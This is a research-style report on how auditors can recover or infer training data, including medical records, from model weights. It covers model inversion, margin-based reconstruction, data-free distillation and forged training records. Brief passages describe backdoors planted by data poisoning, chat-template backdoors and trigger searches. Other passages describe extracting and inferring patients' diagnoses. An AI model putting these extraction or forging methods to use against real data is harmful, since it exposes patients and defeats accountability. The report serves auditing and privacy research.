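# What auditors can learn from model weights without the training data

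## What does an auditor hold when it holds only the weights?

The weights of an AI model, also called its parameters, are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions of them. They are stored as ordinary files, which a developer can give to a regulator or post for anyone to download. The text the model learned from is separate, and often stays with the developer. Models with downloadable weights, known as open-weight models, made up more than half of the commercially available models in April 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

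*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as a structured evaluation that identifies risks by assessing how well a model and the methods behind it meet given standards. Many of the questions an auditor might bring are about the training data, such as whether it included patient records or a novelist's books, or whether somebody planted examples in it to make the model misbehave. An auditor with the dataset could search it for the answers, but one with only the weights has to infer them from the weights.

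### How training sets the weights

A neural network passes numbers through layers of connected nodes, and a weight is the strength of one connection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and training compares those probabilities with what the text actually contains. The quantity to minimise is the loss, which Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, define for a document in essentially this form:

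L(θ) = −Σ log f(tᵢ | t₀, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and f for the probability the model assigns to the token that came next. A token adds about 0.69 to the loss if that probability is 0.5, and about 0.11 if it is 0.9. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss before moving on to the next batch of text.

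After training, the files hold one final value per weight and no log of the training steps. No part of the files belongs to a particular document, because each document shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts and later documents shift the same weights again.

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining runs the procedure over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, and produces a base model with broad general knowledge. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In this report, "base model" means any model that someone trained further to make a later one. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights gives the weight difference, which has one number for each weight and is the net effect of the fine-tuning.

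In a hypothetical case, a company makes a medical chatbot by fine-tuning a public base model on tens of thousands of conversations between patients and doctors, then publishes the new weights but keeps the conversations private. MedGemma, a family of downloadable medical models that Google made from its public Gemma 3 models, is a similar real case. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* names public sources such as MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and reports, and states that Google also licensed several proprietary datasets.

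How the company fine-tunes the chatbot affects what an auditor could find. Supervised fine-tuning computes the loss only on the tokens of the doctor's reply, while causal language-modelling fine-tuning, the other common method, computes it on every token in the conversation. Huang and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning emphasises the doctor's words over the patient's, so an auditor looking for traces of patients' messages has a better chance if the company used the causal method.

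Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, note that a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, while a fine-tuning dataset may take up less than one gigabyte. They conclude that models may lack the capacity to memorise all their pretraining data but can easily memorise a small fine-tuning set. Even when a model has room for the data, it may not have retained it, and an auditor may not be able to extract what it did retain.

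### What is in the files

The download for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with roughly seven billion weights, consists almost entirely of those weights. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files* lists four weight files totaling about 14 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. The remaining files total about 11 megabytes.

One of the small files, 680 bytes long, describes the architecture, including the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, from the company that runs the largest site for sharing models, describes this file as the model's blueprint. As *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) points out, however, the file does not fully define the computation, and the names on the blocks of weights are only conventions until a program interprets them. The auditor therefore also needs code that implements the architecture. Public libraries provide this code for common designs,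 and an unusual design may come with its own.

The tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. A chat model also needs a chat template, which turns a list of messages into a single sequence with markers to show who is speaking. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, two chat models with the same base, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. An auditor who ran the medical chatbot with the wrong template might conclude that it lacked a skill it had. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that changing the template can also change a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same, so an audit of the weights alone can miss a problem in the template.

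The README file may describe the training data in a line or a page. Nothing in the usual set of files contains it.

### What an auditor can do with them

Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights, activations and gradients. An auditor who holds the weight files has both. Neither includes the training data, which Casper and colleagues place in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, but notes that such access typically excludes the training data.

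The auditor can run the medical chatbot on any prompt, as often as the hardware allows, and read the probability of every possible next token as well as the text it generates. From these probabilities, the auditor can compute the model's loss on any document. An unusually low loss on one patient's letter is some reason to suspect that the letter was in the training data, and a statistical test of that suspicion is called membership inference. But medical letters are formulaic, so a model can predict one well without having been trained on it.

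Each layer of a running model produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers search these for patterns that accompany a subject or behaviour, including patterns that do not show in the output. The auditor can also compute gradients for any text, using the same calculation as training. These give the direction in which the weights would have moved if the text had been in the dataset. Gradients can guide a search over inputs too. Model inversion is a search of this general kind, for inputs that appear, from the model's outputs or weights, to have been part of its training.

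The auditor can fine-tune the model. A little extra training sometimes brings out abilities that a model has but does not display. Casper and colleagues count this among the main advantages of white-box access because it lets auditors look for dormant harmful capabilities. The auditor can also compare the weights with those of another model of the same architecture, most usefully the base model.

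Nearly all of these operations require the auditor to supply a prompt, a document, another model, or at least an idea of what to look for.

### Why the data is missing

Developers often do not release the training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met the criterion for stating the size of the dataset, and one met the criterion for disclosing which public datasets went into it. None met the criteria for breaking down the data by subject or for giving enough information to replicate it. Disclosure also does not reliably improve with time. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, but later Llama reports gave only broader descriptions or categories.

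Medical models follow the same pattern. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) compared five earlier open-weight medical models and found that none came with its base model's training data. Three, including MedGemma, also came without the data for the medical fine-tuning. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built one exception. Another is the general-purpose model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose developers used only public training datasets and identify the version of each.

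Companies want to keep a competitive edge, so they seldom publish every element of a model, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In its GPT-4 report, quoted in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of how it built its dataset.

Privacy is a different kind of reason to withhold data, and changing commercial incentives would not remove it. One of the datasets in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) could not be shared because of privacy concerns. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the developers published their code but withheld the weights because they had trained on data with restrictions on its use and distribution. They treated the weights as inheriting some of the data's status, at least legally.

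The data may also no longer exist. An attacker can add poisoned examples to the training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who arrives after the attacker has deleted those examples. The weights may then hold the only remaining trace of the attack.

An auditor who lacks the training data may still have a description of it. The annotation guide in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes models with no information about their datasets from those with a general description, such as "web data", and those with a detailed list of proprietary sources. These differences matter to an auditor, even if they may not matter to the public, because each named source is a hypothesis to test.

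### What counts as recovering the data

"Recovering the training data" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

Content recovery means getting back the actual training examples, word for word or nearly so. For the medical chatbot, the auditor would see a message that a patient once wrote. This is possible only if the model has memorised particular training examples, meaning that it retains them in a form that can reappear. Getting a generative model to output such examples is called extraction. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested a model after further training on 378,000 clinical notes. They prompted it with routine details of a visit, such as the patient's name and date of birth, the date, the provider and the location, and found high rates of verbatim memorisation.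 They also used these details to infer sensitive diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of patients with a diagnosis from patients without it, the inferences scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Inferring a diagnosis is not strictly content recovery, but it can still violate the patient's privacy.

Distributional recovery concerns the dataset as a whole, its subjects and their proportions. Huang and colleagues tried to estimate, from a model fine-tuned on real patient–doctor conversations, the share of patients who were women and the frequency of certain diagnoses. In their simpler method, they gave the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collected many continuations, labelled each one for the property in question and took the average. Their attacks succeeded on several models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues write that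 weights alone do not reveal whether a medical model learned from "clinically narrow populations". That is true for someone who only opens the files, but given Huang's results, it looks too pessimistic about what analysis can recover.

Functional recovery means finding out what the model can do, or obtaining data that would teach another model to do it, whether or not that data resembles the original. One example is data-free distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model without the teacher's original training data. Applied to the medical chatbot, it might produce a set of artificial questions and a second chatbot that gives much the same advice, without recovering any sentence that a patient wrote.

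These results are not interchangeable. Extracted examples are typically a biased sample, as Huang and colleagues note, so fifty recovered conversations can prove that those fifty were in the dataset and still be poor evidence about the proportion of women in it. An accurate estimate of that proportion does not identify anyone. A data protection authority with a complaint from one patient needs content recovery or a reliable membership test, whereas a hospital that wants to know whether the chatbot suits its patients would learn more from the make-up of the dataset.

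### What the auditor knows besides the weights

Side information is whatever an auditor knows or holds besides the weights. It varies greatly between methods, and the most important differences can be arranged in order.

| Rung | What the auditor holds | For the medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The model files | The chatbot, and perhaps a guess that it learned from medical conversations |
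| Weights plus base model | Also the model from which fine-tuning started | The public base model, and therefore the weight difference |
| Weights plus candidates | Also documents that may have been in the training data, or samples from suspected sources | A clinic's own letters, or posts from a medical forum |

The base model lets the auditor separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. This helps only with the fine-tuning data. Pretraining starts from random weights, which developers rarely publish, so the auditor usually has nothing to subtract from a pretrained model. With candidate documents, the auditor can test whether a particular patient's letter fits the model better than it would if the model hadn't trained on it, rather than having to reconstruct the letter. An auditor can have candidate documents without the base model. For example, a clinic that suspects misuse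 of its records has many candidates but may not know which base model the company used.

Many methods that their inventors describe as working from weights alone need more than the audited model's weights. Morris and colleagues present their method, SELECT, as recovering useful data "given only weights of the original and finetuned models", which means the auditor also needs the base model. They also assume that the auditor knows the optimisation method and the number of training steps, and can supply a large collection of text for SELECT to choose from. The more elaborate of the two attacks by Huang and colleagues requires the base model, the fine-tuning procedure, the size of the dataset and a second set of conversations much like the secret one. Even their simple attack, which opens with a greeting to a doctor, depends on knowing that the dataset consists of medical conversations.

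The auditor in Hughes and colleagues has less information than most, with no training data, no clean model for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger, but it does know which bad behaviour to look for. The methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. A much cruder method found it wherever the backdoor worked well, by trying strings one after another and ranking them by how often each set off the behaviour. But the researchers had added the trigger to the pool of strings, alongside about 24,000 random tokens, and an auditor with a suspect model could not be sure that the right string was on the list.

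## Do the weights determine the data they were trained on?

An auditor can recover the whole training dataset from a model's weights only if the weights have enough capacity to store it and no other dataset could have produced them. The weights of a large language model have far too little capacity to store its pretraining data. A small image classifier can have more than enough capacity, but there may still be many different datasets that could have produced its weights.

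### How much the weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a language model can store about its training data. They trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so each string contains 704 bits of information.

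After training, the researchers calculated how many bits were needed to encode each string with the model's help. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a certain token takes none. This is the ordinary training loss in different units. If a string takes 704 bits without the model and 100 bits with it, the model holds 604 bits about that string. They added up these savings over all the strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity.

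The models used the GPT-2 design and had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. They stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit precision, so doubling the file size raised capacity by only about 9 per cent. Morris and colleagues estimate 3.6 bits per weight overall.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. Text compresses well, so this comparison overstates the gap a little. Morris and colleagues put the same dataset at about 7 terabytes on disk, which is under four bits per token and would take very strong compression. Even that is about 1,900 times the model's capacity, which is only about 0.002 bits per training token.

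Models do not spread their capacity evenly across their training data, though. A model may store a passage that appeared thousands of times and nothing specific about most other pages, so its limited total capacity does not rule out extracting particular passages.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight also depends on the set-up. It is a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the strings, and applying it to 8 billion weights means extrapolating from models at least 400 times smaller. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same procedure to another family of small models and gets about 0.8 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 3.6 with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from experiments with made-up facts, and uses a range of 2 to 4. At any of these values, an 8-billion-weight model can store no more than about 4 gigabytes,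 so the conclusion about pretraining data still holds.

A fine-tuning dataset, by contrast, may take up less than a gigabyte before compression, which is within the capacity of the same model. However, the experiments above trained models from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with weights that already store something. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that adapters for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, can store at least 2.00 bits per weight. At that rate, an adapter with 40 million weights would hold about 10 megabytes. If the hypothetical medical chatbot learned from 50,000 conversations of 1,000 characters each, the text would take up 50 megabytes, or perhaps 10 after strong compression, so the adapter might have room for nearly all of it.

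In *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability*, Rass, König and colleagues (2021) use this kind of counting to prove that nobody can uniquely recover a dataset from a model if the dataset has more than k/H records. Here k is the number of bits needed to encode the model, and H is the number of bits of information in each training record. A file of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ forms, and there are more possible datasets than that, so some of them must produce the same file. The size of the model's file on disk can be used as k. For example, they write, nobody can hope to extract a uniquely defined gigabyte of data from a 100-kilobit model.

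The theorem holds in only one direction. If the file is large enough to hold the data, recovery may be possible, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### From class averages to realistic faces

Early attempts to recover data from weights used image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class. Fredrikson and colleagues published an influential method, called model inversion, in 2015. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review that tests ten attacks of this general kind, explains that model inversion holds the weights fixed and adjusts an image, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit a fixed set of images.

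Suppose a face-recognition model has one class for each person, and an attacker wants to know what Alice looks like. The attacker starts with a blank or random image and computes the model's loss for the class "Alice". The gradient with respect to the pixels, instead of the weights, gives the change in each pixel that would lower the loss. The attacker shifts the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats until the model assigns a high probability to Alice.

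The result is an image that the model classifies with confidence, but it may not match any photograph in the dataset. It usually looks like a blurred average of the class. When a class contains one person, that may be enough to recognise them, but an average of everything in the class "animals" reveals very little. A confident classification is also weak evidence that the image resembles the training data. Wen and colleagues used the 2015 method to produce images that look like random noise, yet the classifier gave them probabilities above 0.9.

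Later attacks confine the search to realistic images. In one called Revealer, the attacker first trains a generator on public photographs of other people. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a picture of a face, G(z). The attacker then uses gradients, as before, to search for a z whose face the target model identifies as Alice. Every candidate looks like a face, but it may not look like Alice.

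Wen and colleagues compared the methods on a classifier they had trained on 20,000 celebrity portraits. They scored each method using a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, where lower is better. The 2015 method scored 337 and Revealer 93, while PLGMI, a newer generator-based attack, scored 85. None of the ten attacks recovered a training set exactly.

With a generator, it is hard to tell how much of a face came from the weights and how much from the public photographs. When Wen and colleagues replaced the public photographs with a different collection of faces, the generator-based attacks did moderately worse but still worked, which suggests that the weights contributed a good deal. They also trained a classifier on images, some of which had a black square in one corner. Revealer reproduced the square, and so did DeepInversion, an attack that uses no outside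 images. Researchers also use DeepInversion to make images for data-free distillation, where resemblance to the originals matters less.

The size of the training set made a large difference to how closely the reconstructions matched the original faces. Wen and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets of 1,000 to 20,000 portraits, all containing the same 1,000 target faces. For each face, they asked GPT-4o five times which of the six reconstructions was closest to the original, and took the majority vote. With the PLGMI attack, the classifier trained on 1,000 portraits won for 325 faces, and the one trained on 20,000 won for 68. When a class contains many photographs, an attack that targets the class as a whole is unlikely to reproduce any one of them.

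### Solving for the training images

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) looked for a set of images that would account for the weights, rather than an image that the model would classify with confidence.

Their method applies to a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Φ(θ; x) is the output of a network with weights θ on an image x. The network classifies the image correctly if its output has the same sign as the label y, in which case yΦ is positive. Earlier theorists had studied what happens when training continues after the network has classified every example correctly. The weights keep growing, but their direction approaches one that satisfies the conditions for a solution to the maximum-margin problem, which is to make the weights as small as possible while keeping yΦ at 1 or more for every training example. Examples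 for which yΦ is exactly 1, the minimum allowed, are "on the margin".

One of those conditions, known as stationarity, is the basis of the attack:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The term ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) lists how much the output for example i would change with each weight. The number λᵢ sets how much that example counts, and it is zero for every example that is not on the margin. The final weights are therefore a sum of contributions from the margin examples. The other training examples contribute nothing to the sum, so the method cannot recover them.

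The attacker knows θ and can compute ∇Φ for any image. That leaves the images and the λs as unknowns. The attacker starts with random values for both and adjusts them to minimise this loss:

L = α₁ ‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² + α₂ Σ max(−λᵢ, 0) + α₃ L_prior

The first term is the gap between the real weights and the weights the candidate images would imply. The second penalises negative λs. The third, the prior, penalises candidates that conflict with what the attacker knows about the data. Haim and colleagues used it to keep each pixel between −1 and 1. The αs set the relative importance of the terms.

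Counting equations and unknowns gives some reason for optimism. Stationarity supplies one equation for every weight. One of the networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and learned from 500 images in CIFAR10, a collection of colour pictures 32 pixels square. It had about 4.1 million weights, and therefore as many equations, for 1.5 million unknown pixel values. The 8-billion-weight Llama model has far more unknowns than equations, with almost 1,900 training tokens for every weight.

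Haim and colleagues trained this network to separate animals from vehicles, and another to separate odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, each on 500 images. They recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognisable training images from each network. In a simpler test with 20 points on a circle, they recovered all 20 without a prior, while ordinary model inversion found seven.

The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers trained the networks for a million passes over the data and started the first layers from unusually small weights, which made the reconstructions much better. They also ran the attack 100 times with different settings, producing 100,000 candidate images for each network, and found the best ones by comparing them with the real training set. Wen and colleagues object to this common practice because a real attacker has no training set to compare with.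 An auditor without the training set would have a very large number of candidates, many of them noise, and would need another way to identify the good ones.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to classifiers with more than two classes. The researchers recovered more images from these classifiers, possibly because more of the training examples lie on the margin. They also showed that the method works without small starting weights if the network is trained with weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights from growing. At some settings, networks trained with weight decay leaked more than those with small starting weights. But when the researchers trained a network on 5,000 images in 100 classes, with hidden layers ten times as wide, only a few dozen reconstructions met their standard for a good match.

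The method has not done well on larger networks. Wen and colleagues applied it to VGG16, a much deeper network, with the celebrity portraits. With 20,000 portraits it scored 315 on the distance measure, hardly better than Fredrikson's attack. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the stationarity condition for an easier task, testing whether examples the attacker already has were in the training data.

### Different data, same weights

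Haim and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully explain why their search found real training images, since the equations may have more than one solution. A classifier with only two weights can illustrate this problem.

Suppose the classifier takes a point x = (x₁, x₂) and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. We first train it on a single positive example, (1, 0). The maximum-margin solution is the smallest weights that give this point an output of at least 1. The output for this point is w₁, so the solution is w = (1, 0).

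Now train it instead on two positive examples, (1, 5) and (1, −5). The weights must satisfy w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions and halving gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are again (1, 0). The stationarity condition holds too, with λ = ½ for each point:

½ (1, 5) + ½ (1, −5) = (1, 0)

The same thing happens with 5,000 in place of 5. An auditor who has only w cannot tell which of these datasets produced it, or even whether that dataset contained one example or two.

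*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, have the same problem. An example's activation pattern is the list of neurons that are on for it. If two examples on the margin have the same label and activation pattern, an attacker can merge them into a single point somewhere on the line between them, and the new dataset satisfies the attack's equations as well as the old one did. An attacker can also split one example into two by moving copies of it in opposite directions, as long as both keep the original's activation pattern and classification. The two-weight classifier is a case of splitting, where (1, 0) becomes (1, 5) and (1, −5).

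Splitting alone might allow only small changes, because a copy that moves too far will usually switch some neuron on or off. The paper proves that this limit disappears in one case. Suppose a two-layer network has fully converged and its training examples do not span the input space, so there is some direction in which none of them extends. Then for any distance r, there is another dataset that satisfies the equations and has every point more than r away from every real example. All its points lie on the margin, so knowing the margin would not help the attacker reject it. Much as in the two-weight case, this works because each neuron's weights are a combination of training examples under stationarity, so the neurons do not respond to movement in a direction that the examples lack.

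Real data often comes close to meeting this assumption. Most of an MNIST image is black, for example, and some pixels near the edge are black in practically every picture. For datasets that are only nearly flat in some direction, a further theorem guarantees a limited amount of movement, which grows as the data gets flatter.

Refael and colleagues prove that the alternative datasets satisfy the equations the attack uses, but not that training on them would produce the same weights. It would for the two-weight classifier, because the maximum-margin problem has a single solution. But a network's equations can have many solutions, and training on an alternative dataset might reach a different one. The theorems are therefore strong evidence against this attack when it has no prior, but they leave open whether some other analysis of the weights could tell the datasets apart.

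Refael and colleagues tested whether the attack would find the true data anyway. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, then ran the attack many times with initial guesses on spheres of different sizes. Starting on the sphere of radius 1 simulates an attacker who knows the scale of the data, and starting on a much larger sphere simulates one who does not. The reconstructions got further from the real points as the initial radius got further from 1, but the final loss stayed between 330 and 332, so an attacker could not have used it to pick out the good runs.

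A more realistic test used CIFAR images and the three-layer design from Haim and colleagues, with every pixel value shifted by a constant unknown to the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions retained vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they failed entirely. The reconstructions resembled averages of several training images, which is what merging would produce.

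Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues conclude that networks closer to full convergence are less vulnerable, because the attacker has more alternative training sets to rule out. Both can be right, since Haim and colleagues had a prior that ruled out many of the alternatives, and Refael and colleagues' theorems assume that the attacker has none.

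### What outside knowledge adds

The two-weight classifier also shows how a prior can make the attack succeed. Suppose the auditor knows that all the examples are positive and that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, as pixel brightness often does. Any example on the margin must have 1 as its first coordinate. The second coordinates, weighted by their λs, must add up to zero, and since none can be negative, they must all be zero. The only possible example is therefore (1, 0), although the auditor still cannot tell how many copies of it there were. Knowing instead that every example has length 1 would also leave only (1, 0), since (1, 5), for instance, has a length of about 5.1.

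Photographs are a much larger version of the same case. Splitting a photograph means adding some pattern to one copy and subtracting it from the other. If the pattern covers a black part of the original, one of the copies needs negative brightness. Merging two photographs gives something like a double exposure, which a person would recognise as wrong. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar colours, whereas nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Knowing all this would exclude the distant alternatives, but not every alternative, since a faint and smooth change might pass unnoticed.

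Haim and colleagues used a much weaker prior, with only a range for the pixel values and a sensible scale for the initial guesses. That range contains no information about any particular ship or horse, so the detail in the recovered images must have come from the weights. The prior kept the search in a region where it could find that detail.

Refael and colleagues suggest that developers could protect their data with a secret shift like the one in the CIFAR experiment. This might be awkward, because anyone who runs the model has to apply the same shift to new images unless the developer finds a way to build it into the network. The researchers also note that an attacker might be able to infer the range of the data from the model.

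Weights can reveal private information even when many datasets could have produced them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) states the condition for privacy as a set of feasible reconstructions that is "sufficiently large or uninformative". In the two-weight case, infinitely many datasets of positive examples are possible, but every margin example in them has 1 as its first coordinate. If that coordinate recorded a diagnosis, anyone with the weights could infer it for every margin example.

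Two recent papers prove that recovery is possible under stronger assumptions. In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks in which each neuron raises its input to some power. If the power is 1, the weights determine only a weighted sum of the examples, as in the two-weight case. If it is 2, the individual examples are still undetermined. If it is 3 or higher, the equations almost always determine every margin example exactly, provided that the examples have length 1 and are linearly independent and that the network is wide enough. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, their formula requires at least 307,720 neurons when the power is 3. Haim and colleagues used 1,000 per layer. The width condition can hold only if the training examples span the input space, so the result does not contradict the theorem about unbounded distances.

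*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that training data can be approximately recovered from a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the second layer learns. The proof assumes that the examples have a known length, the network is very wide, the attacker has the weights from before training, and the attacker's search finds the best possible solution. A narrower network is enough if the data occupies only a few dimensions of the input space and the attacker knows which ones. In experiments with ordinary two-layer networks, the change in the first layer's weights during training approximately revealed these dimensions. For a fine-tuned model, the weights from before training are those of the base model, but these theorems do not extend to language models.

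A list of every possible example would be an even stronger prior. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) considers an attacker who designs a family of data distributions and knows which one generated the data. This attacker can turn a good membership test into a reconstruction by running the test on the possible examples and keeping those that pass. The test's false positive rate must be very low and must fall with the square of the dataset's size. Trying every possibility might be feasible for something like a four-digit code, which has only 10,000, but there are too many possible photographs to try them all.

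### Denying and forging a training set

Because different data can give the same weights, a developer could deny having used a particular dataset. Rass and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the developer can pick almost any decoy data, even random numbers, and construct a training rule that leads from the decoys to the published model. The model will predict the decoys badly, so the developer designs a measure of total error for which the published weights are a local minimum, meaning that no small change to them would reduce the error. In a test on a regression model with six weights, refitting the model to random decoys recovered each weight to within 0.002.

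The proof assumes that the developer can choose the error measure afterwards. It also requires a technical condition that generally fails when there are more weights than data points, as in the networks that Haim and colleagues attacked. Rass and colleagues claim only that the possibility may be enough for a denial, not that the construction is efficient for neural networks. As a remedy, they propose that developers publish the error measure and the training algorithm in advance.

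Forging changes the data in a training record but keeps the training rule. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea, which it credits to Thudi and colleagues. A full training record lists the weights at each step and the batch of examples used to compute the next weights. The forger replaces any batch that contains a disputed example with one that doesn't contain it but has nearly the same gradient, and leaves the recorded weights unchanged. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner could use a forged record to rebut a claim that a given example was in the training data.

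Two different datasets can train the two-weight classifier to exactly the same weights. If the weights start at (0, 0) and are trained on the average loss, (1, 5) and (1, −5) together give the same gradient at every step as (1, 0) alone. The weights therefore follow the same path, so an auditor could not tell the datasets apart even with a log of all the intermediate weights.

For real networks, Thudi and colleagues proved that a forger can get as close as desired to the true gradient, but they assumed that both datasets come from the same distribution, that the forger can sample freely from it and that batches can be as large as necessary. Suliman and colleagues tested existing forging methods. Because of rounding, repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so a forgery can go unnoticed if its error is no larger than those differences. The errors they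 found were much larger, often by several orders of magnitude, so a verifier who recomputed the steps would notice. If pixels can take any value, there may be infinitely many exact forgeries. Finding one made of valid images, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and proper labels, is much harder, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

Their check requires the training record. An auditor who has only the final weights and the developer's claims about the data has no training steps to recompute.

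## What does data-free distillation recover?

An auditor who cannot tell which dataset produced a model may still be able to reproduce the model's behavior. Data-free distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher on artificial inputs, whereas ordinary distillation uses the teacher's training data or similar data.

### Learning from a teacher's outputs

In ordinary training, the label on a picture tells an image classifier only that it shows a cat. A teacher might give the same picture a probability of 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck, which also indicates that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed in 2015 that students should learn from these probabilities. Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, write the loss as

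L = (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ Tᵢ(xⱼ) ln [Tᵢ(xⱼ) / Sᵢ(xⱼ)]

Here Tᵢ(xⱼ) and Sᵢ(xⱼ) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class i for input xⱼ, and N is the number of inputs. The loss is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities all match. If the real labels are available, researchers usually add the ordinary training loss to this one.

A teacher is often so sure of one class that the other probabilities are close to zero. Researchers therefore divide the teacher's raw scores, called logits, by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities above become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, which gives the resemblance to a dog more weight.

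This loss doesn't require the original data, since x can be any input the teacher accepts. In the data-free version, a researcher synthesises a batch of inputs, runs the teacher on them and trains the student on the teacher's outputs. The researcher then makes new inputs, often ones on which the student's outputs still differ from the teacher's, and repeats the process.

The choice of inputs matters more for some tasks than for others. As a baseline, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on images in which every pixel was random. The student of a digit classifier correctly identified 96.5 per cent of real handwritten digits, against 99.3 per cent for its teacher. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, the same approach gave 14 per cent accuracy, barely better than the 10 per cent expected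 from guessing.

### Two ways to make images

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov et al., 2020) introduced DeepInversion, which starts from noise and uses gradients to adjust the pixels, much as model inversion attacks on face classifiers do. It also uses running averages stored in the batch-normalisation layers of many image classifiers. During training, such a layer rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images, and keeps running averages of both. These averages summarise the real training data as the network represents it, and they come with the weights because the finished model needs them to process new images.

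For an image x̂ meant to belong to class y, the main terms of the loss are:

L = L_CE(x̂, y) + Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x̂) − μₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ(x̂) − σ²ₗ‖ )

The first term is low when the teacher assigns the image to class y. The second measures how far the mean and variance of the synthetic images' features are from the stored values μₗ and σ²ₗ, summed over all batch-normalisation layers. An adaptive version adds a third term that favours images on which the teacher and student disagree, so that later images cover what the student has not yet learned.

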